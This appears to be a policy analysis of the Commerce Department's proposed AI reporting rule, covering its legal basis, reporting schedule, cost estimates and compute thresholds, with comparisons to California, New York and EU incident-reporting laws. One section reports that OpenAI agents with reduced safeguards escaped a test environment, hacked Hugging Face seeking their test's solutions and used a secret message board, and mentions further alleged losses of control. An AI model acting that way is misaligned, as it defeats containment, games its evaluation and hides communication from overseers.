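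The weakest part is the open-ended topic covering "other information" on safety and reliability, which has no necessary link to defence. The proposed definition of red-teaming causes a similar problem, because BIS gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" in the Federal Register as an example of the flaws such testing is meant to find. BIS could then have used a statute on military supply to ask a company for the results of tests for racial bias, and Mehra's complaint would have had some force in that case. BIS could have avoided this by limiting the questions to the dangers it had listed in its commentary.

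### How a court might have decided

A court could have rejected BIS's view that the act's "industry studies" included a permanent reporting system, even if it found that view reasonable. In June 2024, less than three months before the proposal, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. It overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges since 1984 had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's expertise.

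But the Court also recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion deliberately, and it cited "appropriate" as a word that does so. Judges then decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency stayed within them. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion". *Loper Bright* would therefore have mattered most to the meaning of terms such as "national defense", and less to whether BIS needed a particular report or needed it every quarter.

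Mehra thinks a court might have applied the major questions doctrine instead. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to use an extraordinary power of great economic or political significance. She points to the likely cost of compliance and to the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. The rule was politically significant, but the argument that it was economically significant is weak. Even ten times BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year would be the work of only about 25 full-time employees, in an industry whose annual revenue Mehra puts at over $214 billion.

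No judge considered these arguments. Courts generally review only final rules, and BIS never issued one. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued in January 2024, on the day BIS sent out its first survey, but only for records. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), the foundation wanted to learn why the administration had invoked the DPA, and agencies had not answered its Freedom of Information Act requests.

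Bullock thought a legal challenge unlikely in any case, because it would probably have had to come from a company that the rule covered. Anthropic and OpenAI filed comments but did not publicise them, and he reports that neither objected to mandatory reporting as such. OpenAI came closest to raising a legal point when it asked BIS to use the information only to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The phrase comes from Biden's order, and the request would have limited BIS to the purpose for which he had invoked the act.

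### What Congress did

The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but also urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have ended the argument over section 705. Bullock wanted the same "in an ideal world". Schmidt and Kimbrell, who opposed the rule, also wrote that if AI needed such broad oversight, Congress should provide it by legislation. Congress has not passed such a law. Mehra doubted that it could, and expected that any law it did pass would give wide powers to agencies that depend on the industry for their information.

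Congress has had trouble keeping the DPA in force. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) does not list section 705 among the few permanent sections. The temporary sections expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived them that November, but only until 30 January 2026. In December it extended them to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service noted in an update the following February.

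The DPA Modernization Act, which would renew the DPA for five years, was still pending in mid-August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview. In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap law that extends various expiring programmes and authorities to 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). It is unclear whether the law extends the DPA.

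If the act is no longer in effect, section 705 may still be. The President can use the section while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would mean until 30 September 2028. The clause that ends the act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4564*, makes no exception for section 705, but the two extra years would be pointless if the section expired with the rest of the act. Presumably Congress wanted the government to be able to finish investigations and enforce old obligations. A new and permanent reporting rule would be much harder to defend on that basis, because little of the act would remain for the reports to help administer.

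## How often companies should report and what it would cost

BIS proposed four notifications a year, each covering a company's plans for the next six months. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and SIIA (2024) told BIS this was too often. Chaudhry, in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), accepted the schedule but thought too much could happen between filing dates. Eight of the eleven organisations either endorsed the schedule or proposed changes to it.

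| Organisation | Regular reports | Reports in between |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Annual | None proposed |
| CCIA | Semi-annual or annual, with 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30 | None proposed |
| SIIA | Semi-annual or annual | None proposed |
| Center for AI Policy | Quarterly | None proposed |
| Future of Life Institute | Quarterly | Within one week of discovering unforeseen behaviour |
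| Palisade Research | No change proposed | Within five days of a major capability improvement with imminent defence implications |
| IAPS | No change proposed | On sudden breakthroughs, with no set deadline |
| MIRI | Quarterly for now, with the interval later tied to the length of training runs | Promptly, for example within one business week |

### What each schedule would miss

The six-month window limits how far apart the reports can be. BIS would normally hear of a planned training run twice if companies file every three months, and once if they file every six. Annual reports would leave out plans for half the year. A company filing on 15 January would list its plans up to 15 July, and BIS would not hear about an autumn run until the following January. Annual reporting would work only if companies looked a full year ahead, which the Chamber did not propose. MIRI doubted that developers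 know all their plans even six months ahead.

MIRI also wrote that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. It preferred quarterly reports, but could apparently have tolerated the six-monthly schedule that CCIA and SIIA were willing to accept. The closest option to a compromise might have been a report every six months plus a duty to report surprises in between, though the trade associations gave no view on that duty.

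Even with quarterly reporting, a company could decide on a reportable training run just after filing and finish it well before the next filing date, because a cluster at the reporting threshold could complete one in under 12 days at full speed. BIS would then learn of the run up to three months late, or possibly never if notifications had to cover only future plans, as the operative sentence on timing suggests. MIRI used this kind of unplanned run as its main example of an event that could trigger a report. It pointed out that event-triggered reports would also remove a reason to start a risky run right after filing.

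Chaudhry and Palisade Research chose reporting triggers that require more judgement than a decision to start a large training run, which is easy to date. Chaudhry defined unforeseen behaviours as dual-use capabilities that no one would reasonably have expected from a company's planned activities. Two engineers at the same company could disagree about whether a test result met that standard, and the company would have an interest in concluding that the result was expected.

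MIRI proposed tying the reporting interval to the typical length of large training runs. If runs became longer, reports would become rarer, even though MIRI expected faster progress to require more frequent ones. MIRI partly anticipated this, accepting that run length might stop being a useful guide because developers can improve a model after its main training, or get more out of it by using more computing power when it answers. It gave no formula, so BIS would still have had to choose the interval by judgement.

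### The estimate of 5,000 hours

The Federal Register notice does not explain how BIS reached its estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and it gives no cost in dollars.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce divided the estimated total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, the top of BIS's range, and called the resulting 333 hours the "maximum" for each. It is the lowest average the estimate allows, because dividing the same total among fewer companies gives each one more work, such as 500 hours for ten companies or 1,000 for five. The Chamber was arguing that the rule would be a heavy burden, so its mistake weakened its case. CCIA was more accurate when it called 333 hours an average.

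BIS may instead have started with about 333 hours per company and multiplied by 15. If so, fewer companies would reduce the total without adding work for each. But 333 hours would still be an average, because a company with several clusters and models would have more to report than a company with one.

Spread over four reports, 333 hours is about 83 hours per report, or two weeks' work for one person. That would have to cover the notification, the answers to BIS's questions and any corrections. Because the questions would involve engineers, security staff and lawyers, the trade associations may well have been right that this was too low, though they published no figures. BIS could have asked the companies that answered the January 2024 survey how long it took them, but the notice does not mention whether it did.

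Rough arithmetic supports the Center for AI Policy's view that this cost would be small compared with that of the models and clusters themselves. If BIS underestimated the hours by a factor of ten and an hour of staff time costs $200, the rule would cost the whole industry $10 million a year. A single cluster above the threshold needs tens of thousands of AI chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, plus a building and electricity.

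Besides the cost, the associations objected to the loss of engineers' time, which a company cannot easily make up by hiring compliance staff. This objection is a better argument for asking fewer questions than for asking them less often.

BIS noted that its training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it expected the rule to affect few companies at first but more over time. METR also expected it to affect only a limited number of organisations, "if any, at present".

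### Whether companies would have to report the same thing twice

The trade associations asked about repeat reports of the same cluster, and SIIA asked the same question about models in continuous use. The answer differs between parts of the Federal Register notice.

In its commentary, BIS said companies that had fully answered the January 2024 survey would report only additions, updates or changes. A company with nothing new since its last report could send "a simple notification to that effect", but it would have to keep filing every quarter as long as it met the reporting requirements.

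The proposed section 702.7 lets a company affirm that it has no applicable activities, but it does not include the exemption for earlier answers or the short notice of no changes. It also describes those activities as events, namely conducting a training run or "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Biden's order used "possess", which describes a continuing state.

A company might buy a large cluster, report it, and then run it unchanged. On a literal reading of section 702.7, the company has no applicable activity once the purchase is over, so it affirms this for seven quarters and stops. Under the commentary, it still has a cluster above the threshold, so it sends a short notice every quarter for as long as it keeps the cluster. A cautious lawyer might read "developing" a cluster to include operating and maintaining it, in which case the company would send BIS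 a full notification and face a new round of questions every quarter.

Planned training runs raise the same difficulty. A company that reported a run in April and still planned it in July would have to identify it again, and under the proposed section BIS would send questions after a notification. The section has no short form for an unchanged plan. If BIS had finalized the rule as proposed, the section would have bound companies, and the commentary would only have helped to interpret it.

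Chaudhry, who supported a stronger rule, feared that reports limited to one quarter would leave out what a company had already done. He wanted the first report to cover all applicable activities and safety measures up to that date, and later reports to describe changes to those measures. CCIA wanted companies to report a model or cluster in detail once and then only affirm that it was still in operation. The two proposals are compatible, since companies could file one full report followed by short updates.

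Requiring one full report a year and short notices in the other three quarters could have saved more work than requiring a full report every six months. If each full report takes 83 hours, as BIS's lowest average implies, two a year take 166 hours. One full report and three two-hour notices take 89 hours. The two-hour figure is a guess, but each notice would have to take more than 27 hours before the six-monthly schedule took less work. The saving would be smaller for companies whose plans changed every quarter, which are also the companies BIS would most want to hear from.

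### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that had commented on the BIS proposal. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believed the agents had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and went looking for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company had never released.

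Applying the 2024 proposal to the public dates in this case gives a test of the quarterly reporting schedule. The test is original analysis, since the rule never took effect. It assumes that OpenAI had a training run or cluster above the reporting thresholds and that BIS sent its questions on the day each notification arrived.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the proposed rule would have required |
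|---|---|---|
| 15 April | | Notification of plans up to 15 October |
| May | The behaviour behind the attack emerges at OpenAI | Answers to BIS's April questions, by 15 May |
| 9–13 July | The attack | Nothing |
| 15 July | | Notification of plans up to 15 January 2027 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Nothing |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Nothing |
| 14 August | | Answers to BIS's July questions |
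| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | Nothing |
| 20 September | Another agent allegedly escapes, during a training run | Nothing |
| 15 October | | Notification of plans up to 15 April 2027 |
| 14 November | | Answers to BIS's October questions |

The attack would not have triggered a report because OpenAI was testing models, and the proposed rule applied to training them and acquiring clusters. A notification was due two days after the attack ended, but it only had to list future plans. The escape on 20 September allegedly happened during a training run, but the rule would have required OpenAI to report the run and not the escape.

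On 14 August, the government would most likely have received an account of the attack in OpenAI's answers. BIS had to ask about red-team results, and the tests that led to the attack resemble red-teaming. OpenAI could have argued that an escape is not a test result, but it would have had more trouble avoiding the fourth topic, which covers "activities or risks" that raise national security concerns. That topic would have been the most useful here, although it had the weakest legal basis.

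By 14 August, the attack had been public for almost a month. If reports had been due annually in January, the answers would have arrived in February 2027. Reports due each January and July would have produced the same result as quarterly ones, but only because the attack came just before a filing date.

The rule might have been more useful before July. If the unreleased model took more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would have had to report the planned training run, normally months ahead, and then answer questions about its security. BIS would have known about a powerful model that was unknown to the public, but not that the model would attack anyone.

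Requiring a report after a particular event would have raised a different problem, deciding when the reporting period starts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the start of the behaviour to more than two months before the attack. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that the company learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made its public announcement on 21 July, so a deadline counted from discovery would have started running by then at the latest, while one counted from when OpenAI should have known might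 have started weeks earlier, before the attack.

BIS's draft defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, but never used the definition. BIS could have used it in an event-triggered reporting duty.

Whether a company would have had to report an incident also depends on how the trigger was worded. Chaudhry's "unforeseen system behaviors" would probably have covered agents that attacked another company without instructions. Palisade Research's trigger was a "major capability improvement", so OpenAI could have said that the attack didn't qualify because it used abilities the company already knew about. MIRI's more general call for notice of "potentially risky developments" would have covered the attack, but MIRI did not draft it as a precise duty.

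Incidents that never became public make a stronger case for regular reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state counts 27 such incidents that the company had reported publicly. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. But if the numbers are right, more than 50 incidents had not been made public. If BIS had asked a well-drafted question every quarter, it could have learned of them within months, even if each seemed too minor to report on its own.

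California obtained the number through an investigation, and it accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge. BIS could also have investigated, because its existing regulations let it send a company a survey at any time. It did not need section 702.7 to ask OpenAI what had happened, though the new rule would have made such questions routine.

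### Deadlines in other laws

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union all gave companies deadlines that run from an incident. California also requires regular reports, on a schedule close to the one BIS proposed. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about in writing. None of the three trade associations asked BIS to let companies propose a different schedule in this way.

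SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

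The next table applies these deadlines, and two from the BIS docket, to the Hugging Face attack, assuming that each deadline ran from 21 July 2026 and that the attack was reportable.

| Rule or proposal | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (not in force until 2027) | 72 hours | 24 July |
| EU code of practice | Five days | 26 July |
| Palisade Research | Five days | 26 July |
| Future of Life Institute | One week | 28 July |
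| SB 53 | 15 days | 5 August |

Any of these would have reached a government before 14 August, the earliest likely date under the BIS proposal, but not before OpenAI's own announcement. The SB 53 deadline falls on the day OpenAI described the agents' secret message board at the Black Hat security conference, an event mentioned in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

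SB 53 probably did not require a report either. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of reportable incidents, but the statute is narrower. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no injuries have been reported. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this covers agents that used unauthorised channels to escape a hacking test.

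The EU also requires reports on the models themselves after a specific event instead of on a fixed schedule. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This single notice largely avoids the repeat-reporting problem in the BIS draft, and officials would learn of an unplanned training run sooner than they would from a quarterly filing. But they learn much less about what a company plans to do next.

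There is little public evidence yet about how well these deadlines work. California's emergency office will begin publishing annual reports in 2027, but these will combine and anonymise incidents, so readers may not be able to tell whether OpenAI reported the July attack. According to CBS News, Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on the company having missed a reporting deadline, although SB 53 lets him seek penalties of up to $1 million.

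The argument about cost has continued over SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association that opposed the bill, complained that it made developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks" instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". That objection applies more to the regular risk summaries than to incident reports, which a company has to write only after something goes wrong.

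## Which models and computing clusters should be covered

The BIS proposal set two thresholds for coverage, 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Commenters argued about whether computing power was the right measure, how companies should count it, and how often BIS should revise the thresholds, but they hardly objected to the size of the thresholds. Newer models have strengthened the case against relying on computing power, but a government that wants notice before training starts still has few alternatives.

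### The threshold for models

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which BIS would count as two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

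Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is well under half the BIS threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, lists the same figure. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold with a model of this size.

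A company chooses both numbers before it starts, so it can tell months ahead whether a planned run will exceed the threshold. Deciding what counts as one run is harder, because fine-tuning also counted as training. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The two stages exceed the threshold only if they are added together, and the proposed section did not specify whether they should be. CCIA found the definition of a training run unclear and wanted a list of exempt activities. California's later SB 53 counts the original run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes afterwards.

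The reporting requirement would have applied regardless of a model's purpose, so a company training a weather model on this scale would have had to notify BIS and then answer questions mostly about dual-use foundation models.

### The threshold for clusters

BIS did not say what length of number to use when measuring a cluster's speed, and the choice affects how many chips make a cluster reportable. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips process them faster. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

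| Precision | H100's maximum speed, without sparsity | H100s needed to exceed 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second | About 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second | About 50,500 |

In early September 2024, days before BIS published the proposal, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had started running a cluster of 100,000 H100s. A cluster of exactly that size falls 1% short of the threshold at 16-bit precision but is almost double the threshold at 8-bit. BIS referred to the "theoretical maximum" for AI training, which arguably means the fastest precision that developers can train with, but a company that didn't want to report could have argued for 16-bit.

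The choice of precision matters more with newer hardware. Nvidia's GB200 generation reaches about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip at 16-bit precision, so 40,000 chips would meet the threshold. The chips perform 4-bit operations four times as fast, so 10,000 would have been enough if BIS had counted operations at that precision.

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, a fairly typical rate for a large training run, a cluster at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. It could train Llama 3.1 405B in about 11 days and reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in about 29 days, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent.

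### What BIS changed from Biden's order

BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it had included the technical conditions from Executive Order 14110, but then asked for comments on "proposed updated collection parameters" that differed from them. Raising the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second probably made little difference, because H100 clusters commonly use 400-gigabit links. Many clusters of the older A100 chip use 200-gigabit links and would have been exempt, but a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

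Dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data centre could have made a large difference to which clusters were covered. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in each of two distant buildings. At 16-bit precision, neither building would reach the order's threshold. Under the BIS version, a fast enough connection between the buildings would make them one cluster of 120,000 chips, which is above the threshold. The change would have closed a loophole, since companies have been learning to train single models across several sites.

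The definition may also have been too broad. BIS required only that the machines be "transitively connected", so two sites might have counted as one cluster if a single link of 400 gigabits per second joined them, though that is far too little capacity for training one large model across both. Cloud companies connect their data centres with much faster lines, so the definition, read literally, could have made a company's whole network one cluster. BIS did specify "data center networking", which might exclude long-distance lines, but it didn't define the phrase. None of the published comments seems to have raised the problem.

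BIS also left out the order's lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data such as DNA, and planned a separate survey of them. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* supported the rule but criticised the word "primarily". Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI, also published its comment but is not among the eleven organisations compared above.

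To illustrate Encode Justice's objection, suppose one model's training data is 60% biological, and another's is 40% biological but twice as large in total. The second model was trained on a third more biological data, but only the first counts as "primarily" biological if the word means more than half. Encode Justice suggested that BIS either set an explicit percentage or use the absolute quantity of biological data, and admitted that both had drawbacks. Any fix would have belonged in the separate survey, since section 702.7 did not use the lower threshold.

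### How the industry wanted to count

The counting method that CCIA and SIIA recommended comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, which sets out seven principles.

| Principle | Likely effect under the BIS rule |
|---|---|
| Count every operation equally, whatever its precision | Companies could not discount 8-bit training |
| Calculate the total from the model's design, or from chip-days and the chip's peak speed | Two acceptable totals for the same run |
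| Leave out recomputation done only to save memory | Lower totals |
| Leave out discarded versions and branches | Lower totals |
| Count models separately unless they have been trained together | A chatbot and its safety filter would not add up |
| Accept approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Hardly any |
| Report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months | Fewer models to describe |

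Some of these choices could decide whether a company has to report. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results and recalculate them later. If they do this for the whole model, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. A run that the Forum would count as 9 × 10^25 operations would perform 1.2 × 10^26. The BIS text referred simply to a run "using" more than 10^26 operations, so the company would probably have had to report it.

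The two methods of calculation can differ even more. The hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed, which assumes that the chips always run at full speed. At 40% utilisation, it would count a run of 5 × 10^25 operations as 1.25 × 10^26. The Forum sensibly suggests using this method for a first estimate and the more precise one where precision matters, but BIS would have needed to say which total was final.

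The rule about variants fits the BIS proposal least well. Developers often make many versions of one model, and describing each would be expensive and mostly repetitive. But the version that scores best on general benchmarks may not be the most dangerous. A version fine-tuned for biology could score lower overall and still be the one officials most need to know about.

Treating operations equally could also have worked against the associations that recommended it. The Forum wrote its principles for training runs, but applying the same idea to clusters would be a reason to use the faster 8-bit figure, and a company would then have had to report a cluster half the size.

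*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the Forum's guidelines as the only openly available ones known at the time, which may help explain why CCIA and SIIA both cited the same short document. The paper accepts that companies need practical approximations, but it notes that the Forum represents industry interests and argues that the guidelines' exclusions leave loopholes. It recommends counting all the computing power a project uses.

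Counting abandoned experiments would measure more accurately how much computation a model took to build, but it fits poorly in a rule about future plans. A company knows how large a final training run it is planning but cannot know how many experiments it will abandon. BIS could reasonably have ignored small abandoned experiments while still requiring companies to report every run above the threshold, because even a failed run of 10^26 operations produces model weights that someone could steal.

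### Whether performance would be a better trigger

The Center for Data Innovation wanted performance thresholds that would change as capabilities and risks did, rather than better counting. It pointed out that another part of the Commerce Department was already moving this way. In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had published draft guidelines telling developers to judge the risk of misuse by evaluating what a model can do.

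Those guidelines, however, advised developers on managing the risks of their own models, which they could test. BIS wanted to be told about training runs up to six months in advance. A trigger based on measured performance cannot work at that point because there is no model to test yet.

A company could try to predict a model's performance by training smaller models in the same way, testing them, and extrapolating, or by testing the large model partway through training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) discusses how developers can identify training runs that need fuller evaluation, and "leading indicators" that give early warning of new capabilities. These methods might support requiring reports during training. They are a weaker basis for requiring reports before training, because the company would be reporting its own forecast, and a cautious company would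 report more often than an optimistic one with the same plans.

Performance thresholds would also create work for developers that turn out to be exempt. Under the BIS proposal, a start-up could establish that it was exempt with one multiplication. Under a performance threshold, it would have to test its models for dangerous capabilities to find out, and good tests of that kind are expensive. This would conflict with the organisation's concern about burdens on innovation.

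The tests are another difficulty. SIIA warned BIS that benchmarks for general performance were "imperfect proxies", open to some gaming and likely to change. That warning was about BIS's questions, but a company has more reason to do badly on a test if its score decides whether it must report at all. METR, which tests models, suggested a long list of benchmarks, but only for BIS to ask about after a notification.

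The proposal already combined the two measures to some extent, using computing power for notifications and a definition based partly on performance for most of the follow-up questions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), published four months before the proposal, likewise recommends that regulators first use computing power to pick out models that deserve notification and further scrutiny, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what safeguards are appropriate. Similarly, the Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities but considers computing power a useful substitute until those are ready.

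The proposal had no way to catch a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS could have also required companies to report a finished model of any size if their own tests showed that it had one of the capabilities in the definition. These reports would come too late to give advance notice, and the requirement would give companies a reason not to test unless BIS made testing mandatory, which it had not proposed. But adding the requirement would have met much of the Center for Data Innovation's objection while keeping the early warning provided by the compute threshold.

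### Whether open-source projects could comply

The center also feared that reporting duties would discourage the informal contributors to open-source models, whose ownership can be unclear.

The training threshold would have exempted almost all of these contributors from reporting. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens performs about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one forty-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. A run that reaches the threshold needs something like 100,000 H100s for a month, and someone must own or rent those chips. In practice, the largest open models have come from companies such as Meta, so it is clear who trained them.

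The objection is stronger for BIS's questions about who possesses a model's weights and how the company protects them. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them possesses them, and the developer can no longer protect them. BIS could have dealt with this by letting developers answer that they had published the weights or planned to, and by asking for security details only up to the publication date.

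Some of the most capable open-weight models would have been outside the rule, because a Chinese company training a model in China is not a covered U.S. person. Epoch AI estimated in an October 2026 *Data Insights* entry that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, and that the best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Officials could still have learned from American developers' reports roughly what open models would be able to do half a year later.

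### Evidence from later models

The Center for Data Innovation's criticism of computing power as a criterion looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, co-written with writers of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the initial stage of training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and using more compute in that stage reliably produced a more capable model. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models.

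One is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computing power of GPT-4o's initial training. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered, which does not count as training. OpenAI has not confirmed how it built o1, so the figures for computing power are informed guesses.

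Distillation causes a different problem, because a small "student" model trained to imitate a larger "teacher" becomes much more capable than expected from the computing power used to train it. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. An American company that distilled its own model trained above the threshold would have reported the teacher, but if it distilled somebody else's model, BIS might never have heard about the student.

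The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The state has since amended the act.

GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, is the most awkward case for the BIS threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less computing power on GPT-5's final training run than on GPT-4.5's because it concentrated on the later stages of training. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both estimates are right, neither training run would have triggered a notification.

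The estimates are uncertain. When Epoch AI estimates computing power from benchmark scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an underestimate by a factor of 1.6 would put GPT-4.5 over the threshold. Epoch also thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more computing power than GPT-4.5 did, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public figure for its training compute.

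BIS would still have had another way to learn about GPT-5. A company that acquired a large enough cluster would have had to notify BIS whatever it trained there, and BIS would then have asked about all its dual-use foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations. The cluster threshold would therefore have made up for some of the training threshold's weaknesses, but only if the model's developer counted as having the cluster. OpenAI has rented much of its computing power from companies such as Microsoft, and BIS did not say whether a company that rents a cluster "comes into possession" of it. If only the owner did, BIS would have sent its questions about safety tests to a company that had not run them.

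Epoch AI and its co-authors did not conclude that governments should abandon computing thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much computing power to use before training begins, and auditors can check the amount afterwards and compare it between companies. The most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing where spending is highest. Epoch AI and its co-authors suggested better metrics, more evaluations, and regulating applications or whole organisations instead of single models.

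### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Several supporters of the rule expected the computing thresholds to become outdated. The Center for AI Policy backed computing power as "an interim and evolving threshold", and MIRI wanted BIS to revise the thresholds regularly based on what it learned from companies' reports. Encode Justice asked for revisions twice a year and thought BIS should move away from fixed computing thresholds as soon as it could.

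MIRI argued mainly for lower thresholds. It cited research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2024 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. BIS would have had to cut the threshold to an eighth of its original level over that period to keep covering equally capable models.

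A lower threshold would cover many more models, though, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) warns that even a fixed threshold catches more models each year because spending on training has been growing so fast. Regulators would have to handle large numbers of them or raise the threshold. BIS seemed to have this in mind when it wrote that future updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities".

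Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the reports are for. If BIS wants to know about every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, however many there are, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If it mainly wants to follow the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise with their spending. BIS wanted to know about both dangerous capabilities and the state of the industry, and one threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. Regularly revising the threshold would have forced BIS to choose openly between the two purposes, though it would not have removed the conflict.

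### How many companies the rule would cover now

BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies covered both the model and cluster thresholds. In September 2024, probably no company had a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which used 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI lists only one other model above the threshold through mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and that estimate is speculative, with a likely range that starts at half the threshold.

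In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80. The projections cover only publicly known models that meet its criteria for notability, and they count a base model and its later variants as one. There is no public count of how many such models developers have released, and compiling one may be hard as companies disclose less about training.

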